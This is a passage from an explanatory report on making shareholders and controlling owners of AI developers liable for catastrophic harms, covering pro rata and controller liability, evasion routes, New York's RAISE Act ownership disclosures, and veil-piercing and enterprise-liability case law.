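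They doubt that many suitable high rollers exist. The owner of a chemical plant has to be rich enough to persuade lenders to finance it, but must have few assets outside the business. The owner must also accept a real chance of bankruptcy, know how to run the plant or choose someone who does, and be willing to own a company designed to leave its victims unpaid. Suitable owners are even harder to find when the equipment is specialized, because lenders will advance little against a plant that nobody else can use, so the owner has to put in more money. Tankers, trucks and hotels are easier to finance because another operator can take them over.

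AI's need for capital makes this escape much harder for an individual. Buying the strategic investor's stake would cost $270 billion. A buyer who borrowed nine-tenths of that would still have to put in $27 billion, and the escape would work only if they had little other wealth. Starting a new developer would take less capital, because a new company can rent chips and data centres. These assets are more like tankers than chemical plants, since a rival can use them.

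Hansmann and Kraakman's second answer for industries with standard equipment was that regulators can easily write detailed safety rules for them. A regulator can specify how thick a tanker's hull must be, for example. This answer helps less with AI because, although the chips are standard, the danger comes from the model a developer trains on them.

### Foreign shareholders and domestic profits

Grundfest's argument does not depend on finding reckless individuals. It has four steps:

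1. Once the law changes, a share in a dangerous company is worth less to an American pension fund, which would have to pay the damages, than to a foreign holder whose home courts would not enforce an American judgment.
2. The foreign holder can therefore outbid the pension fund, and buys the share.
3. Americans who still want the profits buy some other security linked to the share, for example a contract under which the foreign holder pays them its dividends and any rise in its price.
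4. After a disaster, the Americans lose what they paid for the contract and owe nothing more, while the shareholders who do owe money are out of reach.

How much investors would pay for such an arrangement depends on the risk it removes. Suppose the invented developer had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $5 trillion disaster. The strategic investor's expected liability would be about $1.2 billion a year, or 0.45% of the value of its stake. If a bank could move the shares abroad and return the profits for less than that, the investor would save money. Shareholders in an ordinary company would save less than the bank's fee, because the company's damages would almost never exceed its assets.

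In a published reply to Grundfest, Hansmann and Kraakman denied that capital markets make limited liability unavoidable. Their original article had conceded that foreign shareholders were a problem to take seriously, but they thought courts could look through artificial financing and governments could restrict companies from uncooperative countries. Looking through the financing seems the more promising answer to Grundfest's third step, because the Americans who hold the linked contracts are still in America. A law could hold liable whoever receives the gains and losses on a share, including someone who receives them by contract.

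Under Grundfest's mechanism, the foreign holder would also get any votes that came with the shares, which would normally deter an investor who wanted influence. Amazon and Google would lose no votes, since their Anthropic shares carry none. The American investors would also have to trust the foreign holder to pay them, so the arrangement would work best through a country whose courts enforce commercial contracts but reject shareholder liability.

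A sovereign wealth fund, which invests a government's money, could afford a stake too large for even a rich individual willing to gamble. American law generally lets people sue a foreign state over commercial activity, but it limits which of the state's assets they can seize. Developers' need for large amounts of capital does little to prevent this escape from liability, and may encourage it by leading them to the richest investors. A fund with billions of dollars in American shares and property would still be easier to collect from than a foreign shell company with no American assets. The United States can also block foreign purchases of large stakes in sensitive technology companies on national security grounds.

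### Splitting off the dangerous work

A company could also sell its most dangerous activity to someone else. Hansmann and Kraakman imagine an oil company that sells each of its 100 tankers to a different owner willing to take big risks, then hires those owners to carry its oil. They also describe small firms that develop and first market new drugs, and large manufacturers that buy only the drugs that prove safe. Selling the tankers could leave the public with unpaid damages, and a hundred separate owners might also run the ships less well than one company did.

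The AI equivalent would be a small, independent company that trained a model, released it and sold it to a large developer after a year without accidents. The company would have to be independent because a parent would be liable for its subsidiary. It would also have to release the model itself. If the large developer did so, victims could sue that developer for its own carelessness.

Training costs make this harder than selling a tanker. A company with few assets would need to raise billions of dollars for chips, staff and electricity, and its lenders would probably ask the large developer to guarantee the debt or commit to buying the model. Those contracts would show who had wanted the work done and who would profit from it. Smaller jobs would be easier to split off. An independent firm could train an existing model further for laboratory biology with only a fraction of the money.

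The small company might then dissolve before anyone discovered the harm. State laws commonly let creditors pursue former shareholders for only three to five years after a company dissolves, and only for what those shareholders received from it. Hansmann and Kraakman's rule would remove both limits, because dissolution sets the liability date. If the last shareholders had no money, a legislature could make the other companies involved liable too. For oil, Hansmann and Kraakman suggest making the companies that produce, own or will receive a cargo jointly liable for a spill, or requiring every tanker to carry substantial insurance. The Future of Life Institute's model bill uses joint liability for AI.

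Shareholders would still evade liability under a proportional rule, but they already do this under limited liability, where forming a subsidiary costs very little. Hansmann and Kraakman expect evasion to become rarer under proportional liability but more damaging when it occurs. Nobody yet knows which effect would be larger for AI, and the answer probably differs between an investor with a $270 billion stake and a start-up that rents its chips.

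### Suing scattered shareholders

Alexander's objection would apply even if no shareholder tried to escape liability. An American state court can normally bind a person only if the person has enough connection to the state. Someone in Massachusetts who bought a few shares through a broker may have no connection to Illinois, where the victims live. The victims could sue each shareholder at home, but a listed developer's shareholders live in every state, and many of them would cost more to sue than they owed.

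Hansmann and Kraakman compare the Massachusetts shareholder to a partner in a Delaware partnership that injures someone in Illinois. They argue that because Illinois courts can make the partner pay, those courts should also be able to make the shareholder pay if Illinois tort law makes shareholders liable. The disagreement is over whether buying a share is enough like joining a partnership. A partner usually has some say in the business and knows about being personally liable for its debts, whereas many shareholders own part of a company only because an index fund bought its shares. The Supreme Court held in *Shaffer v. Heitner* (1977) that owning shares in a Delaware company did not by itself allow Delaware courts to hear a case against directors who lived elsewhere. That case did not involve a debt that came with the shares, so it is consistent with both positions.

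Hansmann and Kraakman also replied to Alexander, whose attention to procedure they welcomed. One remedy dates from more than a century ago, when states made shareholders pay some company debts. Courts developed a procedure called the creditors' bill, in which one court fixed the amount that all shareholders owed. Courts elsewhere had to accept that judgment, and a shareholder could raise only personal defences, such as having owned fewer shares than the creditors claimed.

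Hansmann and Kraakman think a modern court could collect in much the same way. Bankruptcy trustees already recover money from thousands of people who owe it to failed companies. The court could bill each shareholder and add collection costs for those who contested the bill and lost. A trustee could sell the smallest debts to a collection agency. They still expect arguments about jurisdiction to be among the most troublesome defences. Congress could remove most of these arguments with a federal law that gave one court jurisdiction over every shareholder in the country.

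Having many shareholders is less of a problem with AI developers, because a few investors hold large stakes. A plaintiff could claim 27% of the excess damages by suing only the invented developer's strategic investor, or 28% at Anthropic by suing Amazon and Google. All three are easy to find, and Amazon and Google do business in every state. Alexander's objection matters most for the 47% that staff and other investors hold, and much of that probably belongs to funds.

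### Which state's law applies

A court with jurisdiction must still choose which state's law decides whether shareholders owe anything. If it chose the law of the state where the company was incorporated, shareholders would probably escape proportional liability. States earn fees from incorporating companies, and most of the people those companies injure live elsewhere. Hansmann and Kraakman point out that Delaware would therefore have a strong incentive to cap any company's damages at, say, $5,000.

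They therefore treat shareholder liability as a question of tort law, which decides who should bear the cost of an injury. Corporate law governs relations among a company, its managers and its investors, all of whom agreed to take part. Courts should in general apply the tort law of the place where the wrong occurred, so Illinois could adopt proportional liability and apply it to a Massachusetts shareholder of a Delaware company. By their account, Delaware's statute protects shareholders from a company's "debts" and does not mention torts. The model statute that many states follow is less helpful to their argument, because it protects shareholders from the company's "acts or debts".

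An AI disaster could injure people in every state. If only Illinois had changed its law, only people injured in Illinois could expect to use it, and Illinois has about 4% of the US population. A California developer might also argue that any wrong occurred in California, where it trained and released the model. A federal statute would avoid both problems.

An American rule of proportional liability would not bind foreign courts. Hansmann and Kraakman worry that a country that refused to enforce shareholder liability would attract thinly funded companies that did dangerous work elsewhere and undercut their competitors. They propose barring such companies from certain kinds of business in the United States, or requiring them to carry insurance for the most damage they could plausibly cause. The insurance requirement would be deliberately expensive, to persuade companies to incorporate somewhere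 that recognized the liability. It would amount to a ban for an AI developer, since no insurer sells a trillion dollars of cover. LoPucki would instead require owners worldwide to consent to the jurisdiction of American courts. Either approach should work on a developer that needs American customers, but not on one that publishes its model abroad for anyone to download.

### Making the chartering state pay

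*Incorporating Responsibility* (Verstein, 2024) proposes that when a company cannot pay its tort victims, the state that incorporated it should pay them, rather than its shareholders. Delaware, for example, would cover what a Delaware company could not. Shareholders would have no liability to escape by selling their shares or moving abroad.

Delaware makes about $2 billion a year from incorporating companies, and Verstein argues that part of what it sells is protection from victims' claims. If Delaware had to pay victims itself, it might charge dangerous companies more, make them buy insurance or require a yearly audit of their risks. Shareholders would still have too little reason to take care, but no less than they have now. There is a precedent in an international convention on space objects. If a private company's rocket falls on someone's house, the launching country must pay, whether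 or not that country was at fault.

Verstein has smaller failures in mind, such as a petrol station that closes without cleaning up its site. A $1 billion debt would cost each Delaware resident about $1,000. If the invented developer were a Delaware company, as OpenAI and Anthropic are, a $1 trillion disaster would leave the state with $500 billion to pay. That is roughly $490,000 per resident, or 250 years of incorporation fees. In practice, Delaware could not pay. It might still demand more safety from developers beforehand, but one that disliked the demands could reincorporate in a state or country that made none.

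### New York's list of owners

Any rule that makes shareholders pay for harm requires a record of who they are. New York will soon collect part of such a record under its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Section 1428, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large AI developers to tell the state who owns them (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). The state office that will keep these statements has already opened registration, according to EconoTimes' November report, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

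If the developer or its ultimate parent is a private company, the developer must name everyone who beneficially owns at least 5% of that company, meaning the real owners, even if the shares are registered in someone else's name. It must also name anyone who held that much at any time in the previous five years, which would help a court find people who sold before a disaster. If the developer or its parent is publicly traded, the developer has to name only holders of 50% or more.

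OpenAI would have to name Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation if it were still private when it filed. A listed company would have to name only a shareholder with half its equity, so Anthropic, which is now listed and has no such shareholder, would name nobody. OpenAI would also name nobody once it listed, unless someone acquired half the company, and it would no longer have to provide the five-year history, which applies only to private companies. A collector could find Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic's securities filings, but those filings do not identify every smaller shareholder. Many investors own listed shares through a broker whose name appears in the records instead of theirs, and Hansmann and Kraakman leave open whether the investor or the broker should be liable.

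Even for a private company, the section does not expressly require disclosure of how much each person owns, which a court would need to know to divide liability. A developer must update its statement every two years, or sooner after a material change, so the statement may not show who held shares on the liability date. The section also does not mention convertible notes, revenue shares or computing contracts. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid fees.

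Small companies do not have to file. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the bill that added the section, defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That total includes revenue from companies under common control, so even a small subsidiary of Alphabet would have to file. An independent start-up that trained dangerous models for Alphabet would not have to file if its own revenue were $500 million or less.

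The state will publish a list of the developers that have filed, but the Act does not require it to name their owners. Victims might still obtain the ownership statements through a public records request. The New York State Legislature exempted from such requests reports of safety incidents and of risks from internal use of models, but did not similarly exempt ownership statements. It also let the office decide what else the statements must contain, so the office could require developers to disclose exact ownership percentages and convertible notes without a new law.

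## Liability for controlling owners only

Under controller liability, a company's controlling owners would owe all the excess damages and its other shareholders would owe nothing. Victims would need to sue only a few people or companies, and small investors could keep buying shares as they do now. *A Control-Based Approach to Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (Mendelson 2002) proposed the rule as an alternative to Hansmann and Kraakman's pro rata scheme, and LoPucki has since built on it in a proposal for a federal statute. If a company had several controlling owners, Mendelson would make their liability joint and several.

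### Why the owners in control

Mendelson argues that limited liability does the most harm in companies with a controlling owner. Managers usually avoid gambles that could destroy the company, because they would lose their jobs. Shareholders with stakes in many companies mind such gambles less, since victims would bear part of the loss. But small, scattered shareholders seldom have the information or the votes to overrule cautious managers. A controlling owner can appoint the board, see the accounts and approve the budget. A parent company can even promise a manager another job if the gamble fails.

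A controlling owner can also take profits out of the company before anyone sues. Mendelson describes a mercury-processing subsidiary that gave its parent 33 of its 40 acres as a dividend and kept only the land under the plant. LoPucki argues that even the largest businesses increasingly put dangerous work into subsidiaries with too little capital, collect the profits as dividends and abandon the subsidiary if disaster strikes. No general law requires companies to hold minimum capital or buy liability insurance. LoPucki expects AI and other new technologies to make the problem worse.

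The leading independent developers do not fit this description well. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed to list its shares (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). That is far more than a shell company would hold, but it would cover only 13% of $1 trillion in damages.

Controlling owners also tend to gain more from a company than their shareholding suggests, for example by using its products in their other businesses. Buyers often pay 30% to 40% above the market price for shares that bring control. Mendelson concludes that making these owners liable only in proportion to their shares would deter them too little.

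Suppose an owner with 60% of the shares also receives private benefits worth 10% of a project's gains. If the project gains $10 billion, this owner gets $7 billion. Suppose the expected excess damages (their size multiplied by their probability) are $11 billion, so the project is a loss for society. The owner would go ahead under a pro rata rule, expecting to pay 60% of the damages, or $6.6 billion, but would refuse under controller liability, expecting to pay all $11 billion.

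Controller liability can also deter projects that would benefit society. If the expected excess damages were $8 billion, the project would still be worthwhile for society, but the owner would refuse it because the owner would gain only $7 billion. Mendelson accepts this drawback and expects insurance to remove most of it, because a fully insured company leaves no excess damages for the owner to pay. Insurance cannot do that for AI catastrophes, since nobody sells enough cover. Mendelson suggests that governments subsidize valuable activities that insurers will not cover, but governments would then have to decide which AI projects deserve public money.

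### What counts as control

A controlling owner is a person or company that can direct another company's decisions through votes, contract or other rights. Mendelson's test covers only those whose power comes from owning shares, but it includes owners who could direct the company and choose not to. LoPucki would include people who control a company without owning shares, but would require actual control. A majority shareholder who never interfered would be liable under Mendelson's test but might not be under LoPucki's.

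Two owners can share control when neither has a majority. Dow Chemical and Corning each owned half of Dow Corning, which filed for bankruptcy in 1995 while facing thousands of claims over its silicone breast implants. Its board consisted entirely of the two owners' current and former officers and directors. Mendelson's proposal would have made both owners liable.

For smaller holdings, Mendelson would let courts decide case by case. The American Law Institute, which publishes influential restatements of American law, presumes control above 25% of the votes. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator, has noted a widely held belief that 20% is usually enough in a company with many shareholders. Control also depends on how the other shares are divided. A 36% stake brings little control if someone else owns the other 64%, while 34% may be decisive if nobody else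 has more than 0.5%. A pension fund with 8% of the shares might cast the deciding vote for one director, but this would not count as control because the fund could not direct the company consistently.

A veto is also weaker than control. Suppose the invented developer's strategic investor, which has a 27% stake, could block a merger. That power would not let it make the developer test a model more carefully. A contractual right to approve every model release would be much stronger evidence of control, because releasing the model might be the decision that caused the disaster.

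A cloud provider might be able to ruin a developer by cutting off its computing power. Mendelson's test would still exclude a provider that owned no shares. Under LoPucki's test, victims would probably have to show that the provider had used the threat of a cutoff to direct the developer's decisions. Their case would be weaker if the developer could easily switch providers, or if the contract prevented the provider from cutting it off at will.

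In 1990 a US federal appeals court applied a looser test to lenders, ruling that a lender could owe the cost of cleaning up a borrower's toxic waste if it had the "capacity to influence" the borrower's operations. Banks feared that ordinary loan terms would make them liable. Regulators weakened the ruling, and Congress reversed it in 1996. Cloud companies would probably object just as strongly to a law that treated every important supplier as a controlling owner.

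Other proposals set different limits on who is liable and when. Lo (2025), in *Liabilities of Controlling Shareholders for a Company’s Torts*, would make controlling shareholders pay only if they were at fault, and only for injury or death. Waitzer and Waitzer (2026), in *Corporate executives should have more personal liability for a company’s actions*, would make managers liable as well as owners, and give unregulated AI use as one example. *Beyond "Unlimiting" Shareholder Liability* (2004) proposes making senior officers liable. *Does Control Make a Difference?* argues on moral grounds that shareholders' duty to compensate victims depends on how much control they have, and that a general pro rata rule is therefore unjustified.

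### Who would owe money at each developer

The table gives the likely results under a rule that combines Mendelson's and LoPucki's tests. Under this rule, an owner could be liable even if it had not used its power to control the company, and even if that power did not come from shares.

| Developer | Probably liable | Probably not liable | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, then its founders | Alphabet's other shareholders | Very high for Alphabet, moderate for the founders |
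| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Meta's other shareholders | High |
| xAI | SpaceX, then Elon Musk | SpaceX's other shareholders | High |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | Microsoft, staff and other investors | High for the Foundation, moderate for Microsoft |
| Anthropic | The seven founders together | Amazon, Google and other investors | Moderate for the founders, fairly high for Amazon and Google |

Alphabet and SpaceX are the easiest cases. If either put its AI work in a thinly funded subsidiary, it would owe whatever the subsidiary could not pay. Its own controlling owners would be liable next. Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Elon Musk at SpaceX have each held most of the votes through shares with extra voting power, which should satisfy either test. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have held a narrow majority of Alphabet's votes only together, so victims would have to show that the two act together or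 that each has enough influence alone.

The OpenAI Foundation's lawyers could argue that its power to appoint the directors comes from a special right rather than its 26% stake, but a court would probably still find control under Mendelson's test. LoPucki's requirement of actual control would give the Foundation a better defence. The nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 but could not make the dismissal last.

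Microsoft's stake of about 27% in OpenAI would normally raise a serious question about whether it controls the company. Microsoft is unlikely to be liable because only the OpenAI Foundation can appoint directors, though victims could cite Microsoft's part in Altman's return as chief executive. Mendelson would also exempt a chief executive whose small shareholding was part of their pay, so Altman would probably owe nothing as an owner.

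Anthropic is the hardest case because its founders hold a majority of the general vote, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a "controlled company" under stock exchange rules, and the founders include the chief executive and the chair of the board. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the Trust if employees join them, which would strengthen the case for holding the founders liable.

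But no single founder controls the holding company. If most of the founders cannot agree, its special share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares, according to Lichtenberg. That share also has no claim on profits, so a judgment against the holding company alone might be worth little. Victims would need a rule that also made the founders liable.

The Trust would probably fall outside Mendelson's test, which requires significant ownership. LoPucki's test might include it if a court decided that choosing directors amounted to controlling what they did. But much of Mendelson's argument for making controlling owners liable is that they profit from risk, and the trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic.

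Dammann (2015) argues in *The Controlling Shareholder's General Duty of Care* that owners who control a company without a matching economic stake should remain under a legal duty of care, because they do not bear the financial consequences of their decisions. They would owe this duty to the company, however, so it would not make them pay the company's victims. If trustees were liable to victims, they would probably resign rather than risk a trillion-dollar bill with no prospect of profit.

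Amazon and Google would probably avoid liability as owners because their shares in Anthropic generally carry no votes. Their computing contracts give them some leverage, but Anthropic buys computing from both of them and from SpaceX, which makes it harder for any one supplier to dictate its decisions.

### Controlling owners who sell or live abroad

Mendelson would use an occurrence rule because a court could more easily divide the damages from a long-running tort among a few controlling owners than among thousands of shareholders.

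LoPucki would set the liability date earlier, when the wrongful act occurs. In the example of a model released in 2027 and misused in 2029, whoever controlled the developer in 2027 would owe the excess damages, even if they sold in 2028. Unlike Hansmann and Kraakman's information-based rule, this would hold owners liable if they took the risk and sold before the harm occurred.

Controlling owners abroad are harder to sue. ECGI, a research network on corporate governance, describes a shareholder's suit in Delaware against Profounda's Canadian parent. The court dismissed the claims against the parent because the parent had done nothing directed at Delaware. By contrast, Delaware law treats directors and officers as consenting to its courts' jurisdiction when they take the job.

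LoPucki would require similar consent from controlling owners everywhere as a condition of doing business in the United States. American courts would decide the claims. The government would bar from American business anyone who relied on foreign law to avoid paying, and would impose diplomatic sanctions on countries that shielded them. Grundfest predicted that investors would move passive shares abroad to escape liability under a pro rata rule. They would have no reason to do so under LoPucki's proposal, because passive shares would carry no liability.

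The threat of exclusion would work best on an owner whose American business was worth more than the damages. A foreign company that owed $500 billion might leave the American market rather than pay. LoPucki's plan would therefore be more reliable for a $10 billion accident than for the disasters that make limited liability most worrying.

### Stopping short of control

One objection is that investors would avoid control to avoid liability, but Mendelson thinks few would, because control is so valuable. Mendelson expects some owners to give up control and others to buy more shares, since a controlling owner's liability would not grow with its stake. Losing owners who supervise managers closely would be a drawback of the rule.

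This reply is weaker for AI developers. Amazon and Google already hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, even though no controller liability rule gives them a reason to. They can profit from selling it computing power and reselling its models without choosing its directors. Contracts may therefore give a strategic investor much of the private benefit that Mendelson attributes to control.

If a company had no controlling owner, Mendelson would rely on managers' fear of losing their jobs to keep it cautious. Competition could weaken that restraint. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic, in its filing, makes self-improving AI central to its business plan and warns that it will lose to rivals otherwise. Managers who believe that moving slowly would destroy the company may see caution as the bigger threat to their jobs.

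Disputes over control could also be expensive. A 2012 study that Dammann cites found that about 8% of companies in the S&P 1500 stock index had a controlling shareholder. Mendelson cites earlier research that classified about half of large companies as controlled by their owners. So wide a gap suggests that investors and victims would often disagree about whether a shareholder has control.

Mendelson replies that judges already decide such questions. American securities law makes people who control a company liable for some of its violations, and one appeals court applied this rule to a 24% shareholder who was also a director and officer. A fixed threshold would prevent some disputes, but an investor could easily stay just below it. Even an expensive dispute with one large investor might cost less than collecting from thousands of small ones.

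### Controlling owners who cannot pay

A controlling owner may have most of its wealth in the company, as the OpenAI Foundation does. Lichtenberg's figures imply that Anthropic's seven founders have roughly 10% of the company, worth about $150 billion at its listing. A disaster that bankrupted Anthropic would wipe out most of that value. The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and they could keep their say over the special share even if they gave away 98%.

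How much the invented developer's victims collect could depend on one ruling about control. After a $1 trillion disaster, its excess damages would be $500 billion. If the nonprofit were the only controlling owner, it would owe the full amount, but victims would collect almost nothing from it. If a court decided that the strategic investor shared control, the investor would owe all $500 billion and could pay it. Under a pro rata rule, victims would collect $135 billion from the strategic investor alone.

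A legislature could reduce this all-or-nothing effect by combining the rules. Controlling owners would still owe all the excess damages, and strategic investors without control would owe a pro rata portion of whatever the controlling owners failed to pay. The invented developer's victims could then collect about $135 billion from the strategic investor without proving that it controlled the developer.

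## Piercing the corporate veil and treating a group as one enterprise

Proportional and controller liability would both need new laws, but courts can already make some owners pay a company's debts. A judge can pierce the corporate veil, disregarding a company's separate existence because an owner has abused it. That owner then owes whatever the company cannot pay, while other owners keep their limited liability. Some courts also treat linked companies as one enterprise, which lets victims collect from a company that owned no shares in the one that injured them.

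### What victims have to prove

American courts usually pierce the veil only if the owner dominated the company so completely that it had no real existence of its own, and if keeping the two separate would produce fraud or injustice. Judges look at whether, for example, the owner paid personal bills from the company's account, failed to hold board meetings, took out money the company needed or started it with too little capital. Courts have set no number of these signs that is enough, so the cases are hard to predict.

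States differ mainly over what counts as injustice. In California, bad faith is enough, without proof of actual fraud. But a California appeals court held in *Sonora Diamond Corp. v. Superior Court* (2000) that an unpaid judgment is not an injustice in itself, since every veil-piercing case involves one. New York's highest court requires the person suing to show that the owner completely dominated the company in the transaction at issue and used that power to commit a fraud or wrong against them (*Morris v. New York State Department of Taxation and Finance*, 1993).

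Delaware is the strictest of the three. Its courts look for fraud or injustice in the use of the company form itself. If a developer carelessly released a model that killed thousands of people, the carelessness would not count toward piercing the veil, because victims could allege carelessness against any company. Setting up a shell company to release the model might count. Courts usually apply the law of the state where the company was incorporated, though California's courts have not always done so. OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies, so victims anywhere in the country might have to meet Delaware's test.

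### Ten taxi companies

In the best-known American case, *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi had run down a pedestrian, John Walkovszky. The taxi belonged to Seon Cab Corporation, one of ten companies in which William Carlton held shares. Each company had two cabs and carried the legal minimum of $10,000 in liability insurance on each cab. Walkovszky sued Carlton and all ten companies, alleging that the companies shared their financing, supplies, repairs, employees and garages.

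New York's highest court dismissed the claim against Carlton. The majority distinguished two claims that Walkovszky had combined. If Seon was only a fragment of a larger taxi business, Walkovszky could collect from the other nine companies in it. To collect from Carlton, he had to show that Carlton was running the business himself, for his own purposes, and using the companies as dummies. Evidence that the ten companies shared a garage supported the claim against the companies but not the one against Carlton.

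The difference mattered because the nine sister companies owned only eighteen more cabs, and the insurance on those cabs did not cover an accident involving a Seon cab. Carlton may have had much more in personal assets. Walkovszky amended his complaint to allege that Carlton and his associates had run the business in their personal capacities, and the courts let the amended complaint go ahead.

Judge Keating dissented. He would have made the owners pay because they had drained the companies' income and given them too little capital to cover the accidents that a large taxi fleet was bound to have. The majority answered that the companies had bought the insurance the law required, and that the legislature should raise the minimum if it was too low.

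No American legislature has set a minimum for AI developers. An owner therefore could not argue, as Carlton did, that the company had met the official standard, and victims could not show that it had fallen short.

### Too little capital, and whether insurance makes up for it

American courts rarely pierce the veil for undercapitalization alone. They usually also require other abuses, such as draining the company's money. California courts have come closest to treating undercapitalization as sufficient. *Minton v. Cavaney* (1961) concerned a girl who drowned in a swimming pool run by a company with no substantial assets. Her parents could not collect their $10,000 judgment. The state's supreme court held that people who take an active part in a company can be personally liable if they never gave it adequate capital. California courts have since generally treated inadequate capital as one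 factor among several.

Insurance can count as capital. In *Radaszewski v. Telecom Corp.* (1992), a truck hit a motorcyclist. The trucking company's parent had financed it mostly with loans, and the trial court found it undercapitalized. But the company carried $11 million of liability cover. The insurer behind $10 million of that became insolvent two years after the accident, through no fault of the parent, and the motorcyclist tried to collect from the parent. A federal appeals court rejected the claim, reasoning that a company with $11 million of cover had been financially responsible, even if its accounts showed too little capital.

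This reasoning would help an AI company's owner. Suppose an AI subsidiary bought $20 billion of insurance, about the most that companies now assemble. A $1 trillion disaster would cause losses fifty times larger, but a judge might still find that the parent had acted responsibly. The victims could reply that the developer had discussed mass-casualty weapons in its own safety documents, so it should have planned for far larger claims. That argument sets no obvious limit on how much capital a developer would need. No company can hold enough for a $5 trillion disaster, and a court that demanded it would be abolishing limited liability for the whole industry. Judges are more likely to require only enough to pay for the accidents a company could ordinarily expect.

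### How often courts pierce the veil

Legal scholars have counted the outcomes of veil-piercing cases in four large studies. Thompson (1991) made the first count in *Piercing the Corporate Veil*, and Oh (2010) roughly doubled the sample in *Veil-Piercing*. Macey and Mitts (2014), in *Finding Order in the Morass*, trained a program to classify opinions by the words in them. Douglas Barnard and Peter Oh repeated the classification with a language model and describe the results in *Humans, Machines, and the Corporate Veil* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

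| Study | Opinions | Who or what classified them | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson | About 1,600, up to 1985 | People | Courts pierced in 40% of cases: 42% in contract, 31% in tort |
| Oh | 2,908, up to 2006 | People | Courts pierced in 49% of cases: 46% in contract, 48% in tort |
| Macey and Mitts | 9,380 | People for 1,000, a word-frequency model for the rest | Three policy reasons explain the outcomes |
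| Barnard and Oh | 17,202 | People for 1,000, a model combining several methods for the rest | Capital and corporate formalities matter after all |

Thompson found that courts pierced the veil more often in contract cases than in tort cases. This surprised scholars, because most theorists had expected courts to pierce more readily for tort victims, who never chose to deal with the company. One likely explanation is that contract cases more often involve an owner who lied about the company's finances, and Thompson found that courts nearly always pierced when they found misrepresentation. The gap nearly disappears in Oh's larger sample. Neither study found the strong preference for tort victims that Hansmann and Kraakman's argument would support.

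The success rates of 40% and 49% may not reflect the odds for victims of an AI disaster, because the studies count published opinions. Lawyers seldom bring hopeless claims, and owners with a hopeless defence tend to settle. More important, Thompson found that whenever a court pierced the veil, the company was either a subsidiary or had fewer than ten shareholders. He found no case in which a court made the shareholders of a publicly traded company pay.

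A public company can still lose a veil-piercing case as the parent of a subsidiary. Thompson found that courts pierced the veil in 37% of cases against corporate shareholders and 43% of cases against individuals. Alphabet could therefore be held liable for a subsidiary's debts, but an ordinary Alphabet shareholder faces almost no risk from veil piercing.

The two newer studies disagree about why courts pierce the corporate veil. Macey and Mitts argued that judges do so to carry out the purpose of a statute or regulation, to stop shareholders from misleading people, or to protect the orderly division of a bankrupt company's assets. Their list leaves out undercapitalization and neglected formalities, although judges mention both constantly. Their program's classifications matched the ones they made by hand 76.6% of the time.

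Barnard and Oh also classified 1,000 opinions by hand. They then had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet classify opinions without seeing the human answers. A final model used Claude's predictions, those of a word-frequency model and other features of the text to predict the outcomes of 16,202 more opinions. Capital and formalities were important, but combinations of words and phrases mattered more than any single traditional factor, which suggests that judges do not simply add up items on a list.

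Their companion study estimates that the hand classifications were about 90% accurate. The combined model was about 83% accurate with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 92% with the later Claude Opus 4.5. Even with a better classifier, the studies would show only how judges explain their decisions, which is weaker evidence of what would have changed them. A judge who has decided to pierce the veil has every reason to mention that the company had little money, while a judge who has decided otherwise may leave it out.

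### Treating linked companies as one business

The law professor Adolf Berle wrote the classic account of enterprise liability, *The Theory of Enterprise Entity* (1947). He argued that the law treats a company as a separate person because a company normally matches a real business, so when several companies are only pieces of one business, courts should hold the whole business responsible. Under this approach, Walkovszky could have collected from all ten taxi companies without proving that Carlton had done anything wrong.

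California courts have adopted part of this theory under the name "single enterprise". In *Las Palmas Associates v. Las Palmas Center Associates* (1991), an appeal court accepted that companies under common ownership can be liable for one another when they operate as one business. In *Toho-Towa v. Morgan Creek Productions* (2013), the court let a Japanese film distributor with an unpaid award against one company in a film group collect from that company's affiliates. But sharing offices and staff is not enough for liability, because California still requires, as in ordinary veil piercing, that treating the companies as separate would be unjust.

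The Texas Supreme Court rejected the broader version in *SSP Partners v. Gladstrong Investments (USA)* (2008), which arose from a child's death in a fire involving a disposable lighter. The shop that had sold the lighter sought to hold an American company liable for its Hong Kong affiliate. Texas appeal courts had been treating companies as a single business if they shared features such as names, offices, accounting and employees. The court ruled that these features are ordinary in corporate groups and do not justify making one company pay another's debts. A claimant has to show that someone abused the corporate form, for example to commit fraud or evade an existing obligation.

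European Union competition law comes much closer to Berle's theory, because it applies to economic units, which can contain several companies. In *Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2009), the EU's top court confirmed that a parent owning all of a subsidiary is presumed to have decisive influence over it. Unless the parent disproves this, it is jointly liable for the subsidiary's fine, even if it took no part in the offence. The court held in *Sumal* (2021) that victims of a cartel can sometimes collect damages from a subsidiary for its parent's offence, if the subsidiary's business is connected with the offence.

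The rule covers financial investors too. The European Commission held Goldman Sachs jointly liable for a €37.3 million fine on the cable maker Prysmian, which a Goldman fund had owned. The fund had sold some of its economic interest but kept all the votes, and in 2021 the court upheld the presumption that Goldman had decisive influence over Prysmian. That presumption would not apply to a 27% investor, so the Commission would have to prove that the investor had such influence.

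Regulators can evidently apply enterprise liability to very large groups without a long inquiry into account books and board minutes. But competition fines are much smaller than the sums at stake in an AI catastrophe. EU law caps them at 10% of the group's annual worldwide turnover, so a parent can nearly always pay and stay in business.

### A parent, an investor and a thin subsidiary

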